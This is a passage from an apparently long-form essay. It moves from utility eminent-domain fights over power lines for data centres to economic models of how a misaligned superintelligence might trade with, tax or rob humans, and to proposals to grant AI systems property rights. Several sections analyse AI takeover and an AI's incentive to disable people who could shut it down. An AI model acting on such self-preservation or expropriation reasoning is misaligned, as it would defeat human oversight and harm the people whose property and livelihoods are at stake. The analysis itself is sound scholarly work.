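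Entergy's 58-mile line in Louisiana would help supply a data centre that Meta is building, but many of the people in the line's path are in a different parish from the data centre. Entergy has sued the owners of 14 tracts in Lincoln Parish who rejected its offers, according to WWNO's *Entergy says Meta power lines serve ‘public purpose’ in Lincoln Parish* (2026). The company says it offered more than the appraised value and that the state regulator has certified the line as in the public interest. It also wants the owners to pay its costs in the case. If courts routinely granted such requests, refusing would become more expensive and more owners would sign, making the condemnation rate look even better.

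Maryland forbids a utility to condemn land for a large power line until the state's Public Service Commission has certified the project, which takes 388 days on average. PSEG must survey the route to complete its application, but many owners refused to let surveyors in. A federal judge granted access in June 2025, and an appeals court agreed because the company "likely" had the power of eminent domain. Condon reports in *Landowners petition U.S. Supreme Court in Piedmont power line case* that 60 owners have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The rulings so far concern only surveys and do not decide whether PSEG may take land for the line.

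The University of Maryland's *Transmission Lines and Property Rights* explains that the state's main programme for preserving farmland limits condemnation for housing, business development and parks, but not for power lines. Land in a smaller programme called Rural Legacy appears to be exempt from condemnation for power lines.

State courts still consider who benefits from a power line after *Kelo*. Walayat reports that the supreme courts of South Dakota and Vermont accepted lines that brought at least some energy and better reliability to customers in the state. Mississippi's supreme court rejected a line in 1984 because it would have run into Louisiana without helping anyone in Mississippi. Walayat expects most lines that make the grid more reliable to qualify. The Institute for Justice (2026), whose lawyers represent the landowners, reports that a Georgia court upheld condemnation for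 a private railway spur that opponents say will serve only a few companies. Georgia Power could make a stronger case, since its line will also supply homes.

The Mississippi ruling could matter more in West Virginia, where residents are fighting two proposed lines from local coal plants to the data centres of northern Virginia. They could argue that the benefits go to another state, although a Mississippi decision doesn't bind West Virginia's courts. Utilities sometimes lose such cases. In Colorado, a judge ruled that Xcel had no power to condemn a 550-foot strip for lines from its own wind farms and had acted in bad faith. Xcel has appealed to the state's supreme court.

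### What other customers gain

Power companies argue that new lines help everyone by adding capacity to an ageing grid. Analysts told Levy that rising demand could otherwise cause widespread blackouts on the hottest and coldest days. Georgia Power projects that higher charges for data centres will save each household about $102 a year from 2029. The company's forecast depends on the data centres arriving as planned, but the saving would be a real benefit to people who lose nothing.

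The company says it has to limit payments to landowners because those payments raise everyone's bills. Paying more for homes would raise bills only slightly. An extra $200,000 for each of the 29 homes would cost $5.8 million, or about $2 for each of Georgia Power's 2.7 million customers, leaving aside financing costs. If the rest of the 1,065 miles affected homes at the same rate, the one-off cost would be about $65 per customer, less than a single year of the savings the company projects. Higher payments for all the farms and woodland on the route would cost much more, so the company's argument is stronger for that land.

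### Where residents have stopped projects

Companies can legally threaten condemnation, so many owners have turned to politics. Opponents blocked 75 planned data centres in the first three months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Government can seize private land*. One was the 2,100-acre Digital Gateway, which ended over a technicality about newspaper notices. In November, Ohio voters rejected data centres on every ballot measure. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Ohio bill could allow AI data center companies to seize private* reports that Nashville's council has approved using eminent domain against a developer to buy the site of a $700 million data centre next to a zoo.

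These successes don't automatically help people in the path of a power line. Voters can usually block a data centre only in their own area, while the line that feeds it may cross several others. A utility that expects demand to grow among many customers may still build the line if one of them drops out.

On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a law to speed up energy projects and make new AI data centres cover the electricity costs they add, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026). Common Dreams' opinion piece *BAAJA Sells Out Landowner Protections* had criticised what appears to be the same bill days earlier, saying that it makes interstate power lines easier to build but omits safeguards that two of its sponsors had proposed in 2021. One safeguard would have required a developer to pay a landowner's legal fees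 if a court awarded the owner more than 125% of the developer's best offer. That would have made it less risky for owners to reject a poor offer.

In Georgia, both main candidates for governor in 2026 wanted limits on data centres. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Where they stand* (2026) reports that the Republican, Rick Jackson, would require local support for each project, while the Democrat, Keisha Lance Bottoms, called for a statewide pause. The legislature adjourned earlier that year without passing new rules. Its next full session begins in January 2027, the same quarter that Georgia Power plans to start clearing land.

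## A model of a superintelligence that can trade or steal

Georgia Power can make an owner sell because courts will enforce the sale, and the same courts make the company pay. A superintelligence might be too powerful for any court to control. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that such an AI could still have selfish reasons not to take everything people own.

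Thompson assumes the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its designers did not intend, and that it gives no weight to human welfare. In his example, the AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy or steal the zinc. He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot move out of its reach, and it cares little about the future.

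The economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked for formal models of AI catastrophe, welcomed an earlier version of the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025). He added that no single paper should count as the final word. Thompson's model has four versions, each giving humans less power than the one before.

### When humans can punish theft

At first, governments are strong enough to fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power or cut off its internet access. The AI gains more from stealing than from buying if humans don't punish it, and less if they do. They will punish it only if doing so harms them less than putting up with the theft.

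Suppose the farmer would have to give up 4 units of food to punish a theft. She would punish the theft of her whole harvest of 10, so the AI would not attempt it, but she would not punish a theft of 3. Thompson accepts that humans might tolerate some thefts, as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much. But an AI that took 3 units from each of a thousand farmers would have 3,000, and no farmer would have reason to punish it alone. They would need to share the burden of punishing it.

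### When humans can leave

Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that it has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. People who lose too much can move to a rival that takes less. The local AI may therefore prefer to skim, taking little enough that people stay. Thompson compares this to a 1956 theory by the economist Charles Tiebout, in which residents choose between towns by moving, so local governments compete for them.

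Leaving works as a threat only if people can take what the AI wants with them. In Thompson's example, they move some of their zinc production. The farmer can take her skills but not her plot, and if the AI wants the plot for a data centre, it no longer has to evict her once she leaves. The threat therefore protects a skilled worker much better than a landowner. Thompson also acknowledges that rival AIs might collude.

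Thompson mentions another possible restraint, from a 2018 paper by the economist Joshua Gans. A paperclip-making AI might not seize everything, because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs that it could not control. Thompson rules this out by assuming that his AI is strong enough to control its helpers.

### When one AI rules everyone

In the third version, a single AI rules and people can neither punish it nor leave. Thompson bases this version on *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), by the economist Mancur Olson. Olson had wondered why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily, to the roving bandits his army suppressed. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, so people have little reason to produce much. A bandit who stays and keeps other thieves out can collect more over time by taking only part of what people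 make. He also gains from keeping order and paying for other public goods that help people produce more. Olson called this stake in the whole economy an "encompassing interest".

Such a ruler still takes as much as he can. Suppose the farmer grows 10 units of food when nobody taxes her, and 1 unit less for every 10 percentage points of tax. At a rate of 50%, she grows 5 units and the ruler takes 2.5, but at 60% she grows 4 and he takes 2.4. A selfish ruler would choose 50%, which leaves her with 2.5 units, a quarter of what she would have without the tax.

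She survives, but the autarky guarantee fails because she cannot refuse to pay. In the versions with rival AIs or a single ruler, Thompson's AI never trades, because he assumes that skimming or taxing is always more profitable than buying. He concedes that people would be worse off than if they could punish the AI. He also accepts that the AI might enslave them, in which case it would provide food, education and healthcare if that increased what it could extract.

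An AI ruler might make people much more productive. If its technology raised the farmer's untaxed harvest from 10 to 40 units, she would grow 20 under the 50% tax and keep 10, the same as her original untaxed harvest. A superintelligence may well be able to do this, but it would help her only as long as the extra tax was worth the effort.

Thompson may also be too pessimistic in assuming that an AI gains more from taxing people than from trading with them. In the farmer's original exchange with the AI economy, the AI side gained 3.2 units of food a year, compared with 2.5 from the tax. An AI could therefore prefer trade if taxes discouraged work enough, although it would prefer taxes if people kept working.

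In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Cowen objects that Olson treats a ruler much like a profit-maximising firm, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao. The objection applies less to an AI that wants as many resources as possible, but even that AI might sacrifice some human output to make sure nobody could switch it off.

### How patient the AI must be

Whether a single ruler taxes or steals depends on how much it values future income. Let $S$ be what the AI gains in the year it takes everything, $s$ what it can take in each later year, and $T$ what it would collect each year by taxing. (Here $T$ is tax income, not the cost of seizing a plot.) The AI values income received next year at $\delta$ times what it would be worth today, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1.

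Taxing for ever is worth $T + \delta T + \delta^2 T + \dots$, which adds up to $T/(1-\delta)$. Stealing brings $S$ now and $s$ every year afterwards. The AI therefore taxes if

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

$$\delta(S-s) \ge S-T$$

With $S = 100$, $T = 30$ and $s = 5$, the AI prefers taxing to stealing if $\delta$ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. At a $\delta$ of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stealing is worth 145. At 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing is worth 105. A $\delta$ of 0.74 means discounting the future at about 36% a year, so the AI would not have to be especially patient to prefer taxing.

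The same condition applies when people can flee to rivals, with $T$ as the income from skimming and $s$ as what remains after people leave.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. He warns against designing AI systems to care only about the short term. Some researchers think such systems would be less likely to seek power or resist being switched off, but Thompson argues that a powerful one would also have more reason to steal.

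An AI that can last forever may still lose power soon. Olson thought people had good reason to wish their king a long life, because a ruler who expects a short reign gains by confiscating property. Suppose the AI has a $\delta$ of 0.95 but only a 75% chance of still being in power next year. If it gets nothing after losing power, it values each unit of next year's income at $0.95 \times 0.75$, or about 0.71, which is too low to prevent theft. Rival AIs could therefore help people by giving them somewhere else to go, but could also harm them by making the local AI's rule insecure.

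### When the AI can do without human work

Thompson assumes that $s$ is smaller than $T$ because people who have lost everything will produce less. This makes sense for zinc that people have to mine. But land and energy can remain productive without their owners, and then $s$ can be much larger. The table keeps $S$ at 100 and $T$ at 30.

| Yearly take after theft | Lowest $\delta$ at which the AI taxes | Highest yearly discount rate |
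|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 25 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 29 | 0.99 | 1.4% |
| 40 | None | None |

If seized land and energy yield 40 a year, the AI gets 100 instead of 30 in the first year and 40 instead of 30 in every year after that. Stealing is better in every year, so the AI will steal however patient it is. The case is even clearer for the farmer's plot, where she grows at most 10 units of food a year for the AI to tax and a data centre would be worth up to 100.

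Thompson defends his assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. He argues that even if the AI could mine zinc better than people, it might prefer to use its computing power to design spacecraft or tiny machines and leave the mining to people. This argument has the same weakness as Smith's example of the doctor. If machines could mine the same zinc with fewer resources than the miners consume, the AI would gain by replacing the miners.

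The colonial cases fit this distinction because fur traders and mine owners needed the people who lived on the land, while settlers could farm it without them.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from them but might still harm them, for instance through pollution. People could pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more reason they would have to pay. But they can't pay more than they have, so the farmer with a harvest of 10 could not buy off an activity worth 100 to the AI.

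This answer does not cover an AI that has no use for human work but wants human land. If nobody could punish it and people could not take the land with them, it would seize the land however patient it was. The worst outcome would then not require Thompson's third condition, that the AI cares little about the future.

### Payment in advance

Thompson's last version gives the AI only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in what people produce later. He suggests this could happen if many AIs had insecure claims on the same people. People can protect themselves by producing only enough to live on. An AI that wants them to produce more zinc must pay them in advance.

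The idea comes from Leeson (2007). *Trading with Bandits* uses the reports of about twenty European travellers to study west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villages. The caravans controlled the supply of guns and could leave quickly after a robbery, while the villagers stayed where they were. Villagers therefore often collected these goods only after a trader had paid for them. They took payment in goods they soon used up, such as cloth, tobacco and alcohol, so he could not easily take it back. The trader then had a reason to keep them alive and protect them from other caravans.

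In Thompson's model, the AI can also leave people alone and use its effort elsewhere. Let $E$ be its gain from buying zinc and $I$ its gain from ignoring humans. Because the zinc arrives after the payment, the AI multiplies $E$ by $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient AI. It pays in advance if

$$\beta E \ge I$$

If buying zinc is worth 30 and ignoring people is worth 24, $\beta$ must be at least 0.8. Thompson argues that people will deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI would seize what little they have.

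When the AI pays, people receive the same payoff as when they trade under a government's protection. This is hard to reconcile with Thompson's claim that each successive version leaves them worse off. The payoff assumes a good price, though, and Leeson notes that a caravan with no competitors could have paid villagers so little that they were barely better off than without trade.

That minimum can also be lower than what the farmer had under autarky, when she lived safely on her own with 6 units of food and 2 services. If fear of theft makes her produce only 4 units of food and no services, she will accept any deal that leaves her even slightly better off than that, so the AI benefits from her fear even if it never steals from her.

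Villagers could withhold only what they had not yet produced or collected. Leeson finds that payment in advance did little to protect people whom traders wanted as slaves, because a village could not make its own inhabitants unavailable. References to such payments are rare before the 1850s but common later, after Angola had outlawed the slave trade and then slavery, and caravans increasingly wanted ivory, rubber and wax. The timing supports his explanation, although most of his sources also come from the later period. The same limit applies to the farmer, who can refuse to plant a crop but cannot make her land unavailable.

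Credit is also risky when the lender can use force. Leeson mentions a trader who took ten men and ten goats after a chief could not repay him. Villagers were safer when they owed only goods they could still produce and had little else for the trader to seize. Jefferson's plan relied on debts that people could settle only with land.

Villages with wealth they could not hide, such as livestock, also demanded tribute before trading. Leeson interprets this tribute as a kind of insurance premium through which patient traders helped cover losses to robbers. The system works only if some traders prefer buying to stealing, so it would not help people who faced a single AI determined to steal.

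### Bargains with a party that is growing stronger

Thompson keeps the balance of power fixed within each version of the model. In reality, an AI that governments can punish today might become too strong for them to punish later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because a party whose power is growing cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it is strong enough to demand a better one.

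James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates the general difficulty with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Expecting to meet again does not help, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. The threats in Thompson's model likewise work only if people survive the first theft and can then leave or produce less.

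*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know each other's strength and intentions. Suppose humans and an AI share land and energy that yield 100 units a year. A fight would permanently reduce the yield to 80 units a year, all of which would go to the winner. Humans have a 90% chance of winning a fight this year, but only a 10% chance next year.

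Fighting now gives humans an average of 72 units a year. If they wait, they can have at most 100 this year. From next year the AI could expect 72 by fighting, so it would accept no less, and humans would get at most 28. They do better by fighting now if

$$\frac{72}{1-\delta} > 100 + \frac{28\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is now the weight humans put on next year. The condition holds whenever $\delta$ is above about 0.39. If they cared about the future almost as much as the present, a fall of just over 25 percentage points in their chance of winning would be enough to make them fight.

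A permanent split of 80 for humans and 20 for the AI would be better for both than fighting now, since the AI can expect only 8 from a fight. But humans have no reason to believe the AI would still accept 20 next year, when it could expect 72 from fighting.

The side gaining power usually has a reason to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that models like Fearon's and Powell's therefore predict that rising states will not start wars, but that Germany and Japan did so in the Second World War. Where the prediction holds, an AI's respect for property while weak is poor evidence of what it will do later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the commitment problem makes pre-emptive war between countries more likely as one of them gets close to building a superintelligence.

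The weaker side can also lose territory without a war. Powell describes another model by Fearon, in which territory provides military power, so each concession makes the side that receives it slightly stronger. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, always as much as its opponent will accept without fighting. If control of land and energy gave an AI power in the same way, humans could give up a great deal of both without resistance ever becoming worthwhile.

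Thompson's best reply is that an AI might limit its own power out of self-interest. It could set a fixed tax schedule, follow a legal process before taking property, or cap its share. People who trusted these limits would produce more, so the AI could collect more from them in the long run. Human rulers have sometimes limited themselves for this reason.

People would still need to believe that the limits would last. Olson argued that an autocrat's promises are "never completely credible", because no judge can overrule him. In his account, lasting property rights depend on a balance of power. After England's civil wars and the revolution of 1688–89, no faction could defeat all the others, so the factions accepted a shared Parliament and independent courts.

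Several AIs of similar strength might also prefer shared courts to fighting, especially if they owned property themselves. But Olson warned that a balance of power can produce many small autocracies if each leader can control a separate territory. Thompson's rival AIs each control their own territory, so they could leave one another alone without giving the people there a court that protects them.

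## The proposal to give AI systems property rights

Today an AI system cannot own property, make a binding contract or sue anyone. The company that owns the system owns whatever it earns and may delete the system at will. Two recent proposals would change this to protect humans, on the theory that an AI with its own property would have something to lose by attacking or robbing people.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, argue that AI systems would stay peaceful so they could keep trading with humans. Their argument requires humans to have something the AI systems want to buy. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, the company that published *Life after work*, drops that condition. In his version, humans could live entirely on rents and dividends, and AI systems would leave them alone because robbing one group of owners would frighten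 all the others.

### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems roughly as capable as humans, with goals that only partly match their owners' goals. In their example, a company owns an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40%. A replacement with an 80% overlap would be worth much more, so the company has good reason to shut the first AI down. The AI can't pursue its goals once it is shut down, so it has a reason to disable anyone who could shut it down.

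Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. This result assumes that a surprise attack brings a large gain. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, and say they chose these partly because a prisoner's dilemma is the hardest problem of this kind to solve.

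Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might do better. Suppose humans could still make the AI work for them but had to treat it well enough that it got 1,500 and they got 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather have 3,500 than leave it alone for 3,000. But if a successful attack were worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share. After giving the AI the 1,000 it could get by fighting, humans would have only 2,999 left. They would do better to leave it alone for 3,000, and the AI would then attack.

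### How small trades could keep the peace

The two sides could also sign a treaty promising not to attack, but after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Courts can enforce smaller bargains, such as some computing power in exchange for a vaccine. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from an honest trade. Without a court, a side that takes the other's goods and delivers nothing gets 5, so neither side trades. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation and costs, cheating brings only 2, so both sides deliver.

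One trade earns each side 3, while an attack is worth 5,000, but trades can be repeated and an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. At that point humans don't need to be kind or honourable to respect the AI's contracts, because breaking them would leave humans worse off.

Even so, property rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. An AI that expects humans to attack still gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking first and nothing by waiting to trade. Salib and Goldstein think passing a law would help with this too, by showing AI systems that humans intend to trade.

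The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. If each side values the next trade at $\delta$ times the current one, trading for ever is worth more than attacking only if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} > 5000$$

This requires $\delta$ to be above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the two sides would have to discount the future at less than about 25% a year, which is easy to imagine. With one trade a year, they would have to discount it at less than 0.06%. So the result depends on how much they trade each year compared with what an attacker could seize, and on how patient they are, as in Thompson's model.

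The fixed prize of 5,000 also leaves out what stolen property goes on producing. The farmer's plot would bring the AI economy 10 units of food every year, while trading with her would bring 3.2, so seizing the plot would yield more than trade even over a thousand years.

Salib and Goldstein use Smith's argument from comparative advantage to support their claim that human work would stay valuable. In their example, an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers saves its computing power for that and gives people vaccine formulas in exchange for maintaining its servers. Like Smith, they accept that the argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because it would then do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

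Humans could also sell resources, but Salib and Goldstein note that this protects them only until the sale is complete. The farmer can sell her plot only once. If she leased it instead, the AI would still have to choose between paying rent and seizing the land.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis randomly offered the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But those voters had no prospect of taking over the whole economy by force, so the result may not apply to AI systems that could. Trade also did not stop New Zealand's colonial government from invading the Waikato, although Auckland had bought Māori flour for years.

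An AI could also use its earnings to become too strong for humans to resist. Salib and Goldstein reply that, without rights, an AI strong enough to threaten humans would attack anyway, so granting it rights would at worst delay the conflict. This follows from the payoffs they chose, and would not hold if a peaceful outcome were likely without rights. They admit that the delay could turn a war humans might have won into one they would certainly lose. To reduce this risk, they would deny AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves, and would enforce an AI's contracts only if it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous. Humans would have to remain strong enough to confiscate the property of an AI that broke these rules.

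### Owners who fear being next

Assadi set out his version of the proposal in a blog post, *The Case for AI Property Rights*, and defended it in February 2026 on episode 48 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. He would give rights to future AI systems whose goals stay consistent over time. These systems could refuse work, earn wages and own land, shares or bonds. Humans could own anything except the AI systems themselves.

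Seizing the imaginary plot would cost the AI firm 3 units of food a year. If the farmer charges a rent of 40 units, the firm could save 37 by taking the plot. Assadi argues that the firm would still pay the rent, because a seizure would damage its dealings with everyone else by far more than 37 units.

Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where he puts the value of all property at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to make taking it legal, and Alaska could not defeat them in a war. The proceeds would come to about $3,000 for each person in the rest of the country. Assadi thinks owners elsewhere would lose more than that, because they would all worry that their property would be taken next. That worry would weaken their reasons to maintain what they own. A restaurant owner, for example, has little reason to clean the floor if he might lose the business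 the next day.

Assadi's historical example is Russia after the Bolsheviks took power in 1917. Under a policy called war communism, they confiscated almost all the land and factories and took steps towards abolishing money. Assadi says industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds, and the grain harvest by 40%. He also says Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. He gives no source for these figures. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse.

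Even if it did, the Bolshevik example would show only that a country suffers when it robs the people who do its work. The Bolsheviks took farms and factories from a population whose labour they still needed. In Assadi's future, humans may do no work at all, and a field tended by machines would yield the same harvest whoever owned it. Filan makes a similar objection to the Alaskan example: he can easily imagine being an Alaskan, but an AI that does useful work might not identify with humans who do none.

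Assadi replies that most AI systems will eventually be in that position. Newer systems will make today's obsolete, and the obsolete ones will live on their savings, as humans do. If AI systems set a precedent that owners who produce nothing may lose everything, they put their own savings at risk.

How much this would restrain an AI depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it owns property that yields 10 units a year, and its share of the humans' land would bring in 1 more. It expects to be obsolete in 20 years. If it helps to rob the humans, there is a chance $p$ that newer systems will then take everything it has. It gains 1 a year for ever, but risks losing 11 a year from year 20 onwards, so robbing the humans pays if

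$$1 > 11\,p\,v$$

where $v$ is today's value of one unit received in 20 years. At an interest rate of 5%, $v$ is 0.38, and the AI will leave the humans alone if it thinks $p$ is above about 24%. At 20%, $v$ is less than 0.03, and the AI would rob them even if it were certain to be next.

### Drawing a line around the victims

The size of $p$ depends on what other owners infer from the robbery about their own risk. If AI systems seize land from humans who have stopped working, other AIs could see the victims as "everyone who has stopped working", in which case every AI that will one day be obsolete is also at risk. They could also see the victims as "humans", a group no AI will ever belong to.

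The farmer's numbers can be scaled up to show what difference this makes. Suppose human land yields $G$ a year to whoever holds it, the rest of the economy produces $Y$, and fear of further seizures would reduce $Y$ by a fraction $f$. Taking all the human land pays if

$$G > fY$$

With $G$ at 50 and $Y$ at 1,000, a seizure that frightened other owners into producing 10% less would gain 50 and cost 100. If those owners were confident that only humans were at risk, production might fall by just 2%, and the seizure would still gain 50 but cost only 20. In Barnett's formula, rents rise in step with total output, so $G$ would grow as fast as $Y$. Growth in the AI economy would therefore not make humans safer by making their land a smaller prize relative to total output.

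After *Kelo*, homeowners across the United States could picture losing their own houses, and most states passed reforms. Settlers in New Zealand, by contrast, were eager to take up farms on the land confiscated in the Waikato.

Assadi has another argument, which applies to AI systems that never expect to become obsolete. Filan supposes that these systems, the strongest, do 60% of the world's work, weaker ones do 40% and humans do none. If the strongest robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan answers that the strongest could destroy the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the vacant computers. Assadi thinks the weaker ones could wreck their computers first, which is much easier than ruining land. That threat may protect an AI in a data centre well, but it suggests that the farmer's plot would be safer to steal than almost anything else.

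Filan also worries that robbery could spread, since once one AI has robbed humans, the others may have less reason to hold back. If each AI independently has a 0.5% chance of robbing humans, then with 140 AIs, at least one is more likely than not to do so. Assadi finds this concerning, but says AI systems might police one another to protect the property system.

### If AI systems coordinate in ways humans cannot

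Humans do not trade with ants, even though ants might be useful for cleaning pipes. Assadi says this is because ants cannot understand an offer. Filan suggests that AI systems may one day see humans similarly. For instance, they might run accurate simulations of each other before making a deal, and find it too much trouble to trade with anyone who could not take part.

Assadi compares AI systems to Amazon and humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand how Amazon is organised, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. People can use the parts of the property system they understand, even if others use more complicated ones. But Amazon answers to courts and police that it doesn't control. The comparison shows that a simple business can coexist with a sophisticated one when somebody protects both. It leaves open who would protect humans from AI systems that ran the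 courts.

Filan also pointed out on AXRP that people kill pigs without worrying that this sets a bad example for future AI. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about it, whereas AI systems will know that stronger ones are coming. He also said that pigs do not respect anyone else's right to life. Yet by Filan's estimate, most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, and they have thought about more powerful AI. They might doubt that future AI systems will care how humans treated pigs. An AI could likewise doubt that its successors will care how it treated humans.

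Companies might also have little reason to build AI systems that keep their own wages. Assadi suggests that companies could train them to hand the money over, or that the law could entitle their makers to a share. Filan replies that if companies can train an AI to give up its wages, they can probably train it not to rob people. Assadi thinks that the first systems will be easy to train but that the values of later ones will drift, and that humans would then need property law to protect them.

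### Tasmania

Assadi's argument implies that a society with valuable property will hesitate to rob another group completely, but he accepts that British settlers did rob the people of Tasmania completely. Rising seas had cut the island off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. Assadi says they may even have forgotten how to fish and to light new fires, though he notes that the evidence is thin and historians dispute it.

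Settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century. Tasmanians lived in family bands and, according to Assadi, had no central government the settlers could negotiate with. He describes scattered killings on both sides, after which the British removed the few survivors to an offshore settlement, where most died. He calls it Baffin Island, but it was Flinders Island. Some descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters remain.

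The settlers could take Aboriginal Tasmanians' land while keeping property secure among themselves because the line between the two groups was obvious. A sheep farmer had no reason to think that taking the Tasmanians' land put his own farm at risk.

Assadi gives two reasons to expect a better outcome with AI than in Tasmania. The technological gap there was enormous from the start, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan objects that the gap between AI systems and humans will probably become just as large. Assadi agrees, but expects humans and AI systems to have shared a property system for a long time by then, so his argument depends mainly on the second reason.

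Sharing a system did not protect Māori, who had owned land and traded under the Treaty of Waitangi for 23 years when Parliament passed its confiscation law. Assadi himself says that the Cherokee adopted modern farming and modelled their government on that of the United States, and that settlers took their land anyway. He blames President Andrew Jackson's prejudice and argues that removing the Cherokee was irrational because nations further west would no longer trust the United States. That mistrust may have made later wars more likely, but the United States still acquired nearly all the land.

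In both places, though, the law had always treated Indigenous land differently. Only the government could buy it, for example, so a law aimed at Indigenous land posed no obvious threat to a settler's farm. A shared system would probably protect humans better if their land and AI-owned land were under the same rules, and seizing either would weaken the title to the other.

Assadi also gives examples of conquerors who left people some of their property. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule. According to one story, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the people instead. In each case the conquerors wanted local people to govern, work or pay taxes. These examples give more support to Thompson's idea, in which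 a ruler spares people in order to tax them, than to Assadi's version, in which humans may produce nothing.

### Taking part of what humans own

A smaller seizure might not scare owners into producing less. In the example with $G$ at 50, AI systems that took a tenth of human land would gain 5 a year, and a fall of only 0.5% in production elsewhere would cancel that gain. But owners already keep working despite taxes and compulsory purchase, so production might not fall at all, and the AI systems could then take another tenth.

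Assadi accepts that partial expropriation can be rational. He gives the example of Jefferson's plan, which he calls economically rational, though not necessarily just. He describes it as a partly coerced sale in which Native nations would take up farming and keep perhaps 10% of their land. He also expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property, but distinguishes these from the extinction that worries many AI researchers.

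Assadi puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at about 5–10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk is that a single AI quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and needs nothing from it, which he says property rights cannot prevent. But a farmer who kept a tenth of her plot, and could grow only 1 unit of food a year, would count as a survivor in his estimate, even though she had lost almost everything the autarky guarantee was supposed to protect.

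### Losing ground without a theft

Assadi told the AXRP podcast that AI systems will probably end up controlling most property whatever humans decide, because they will earn more and invest the money. Humans could still be better off if their own property rights are secure, just as a farmer with secure title to her plot can gain when rich neighbours bid up its rent.

Higher land values can still take away the farmer's freedom to stop trading. Suppose the government taxes land at 12% of its market rent. When other farmers would pay 12 for the plot, she owes 1.44 and can live off the rest of her harvest. Once AI firms will pay 100, she owes 12, which is more than the plot grows. She could lease it to one of them, pay the tax and live very well on the remaining 88. But she can no longer choose to live off her own harvest. If the firms later form a cartel and cut the rent they offer, she will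 not have that option again until the tax comes down.

AI systems might also outvote humans, because they could copy themselves far faster than people can raise children. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein would deny them a right to reproduce. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. They point out that foreign companies and non-citizens can own property and enforce contracts in the United States without voting in federal elections, and that few governments tax such owners so heavily that their rights become worthless.

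Some decisions about property, however, depend on votes that come with owning it. Shareholders vote according to the number of shares they own, so AI systems with a majority could stop paying the dividends that some people live on. Parliament similarly counted consent to English enclosure by the value of each owner's land. Under that rule, an AI that had bought four-fifths of a parish at fair prices could have enclosed the rest over the objections of everyone who lived there.

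## Property law under the influence of AI owners

If an AI had bought four-fifths of the land in an English parish, enclosing the rest would have been legal. Owners have whatever rights the law currently grants them, and anyone with enough influence can change the law. A farmer in that parish could therefore have kept her title and still lost the ability to live on her plot.

### An essay that took ownership for granted

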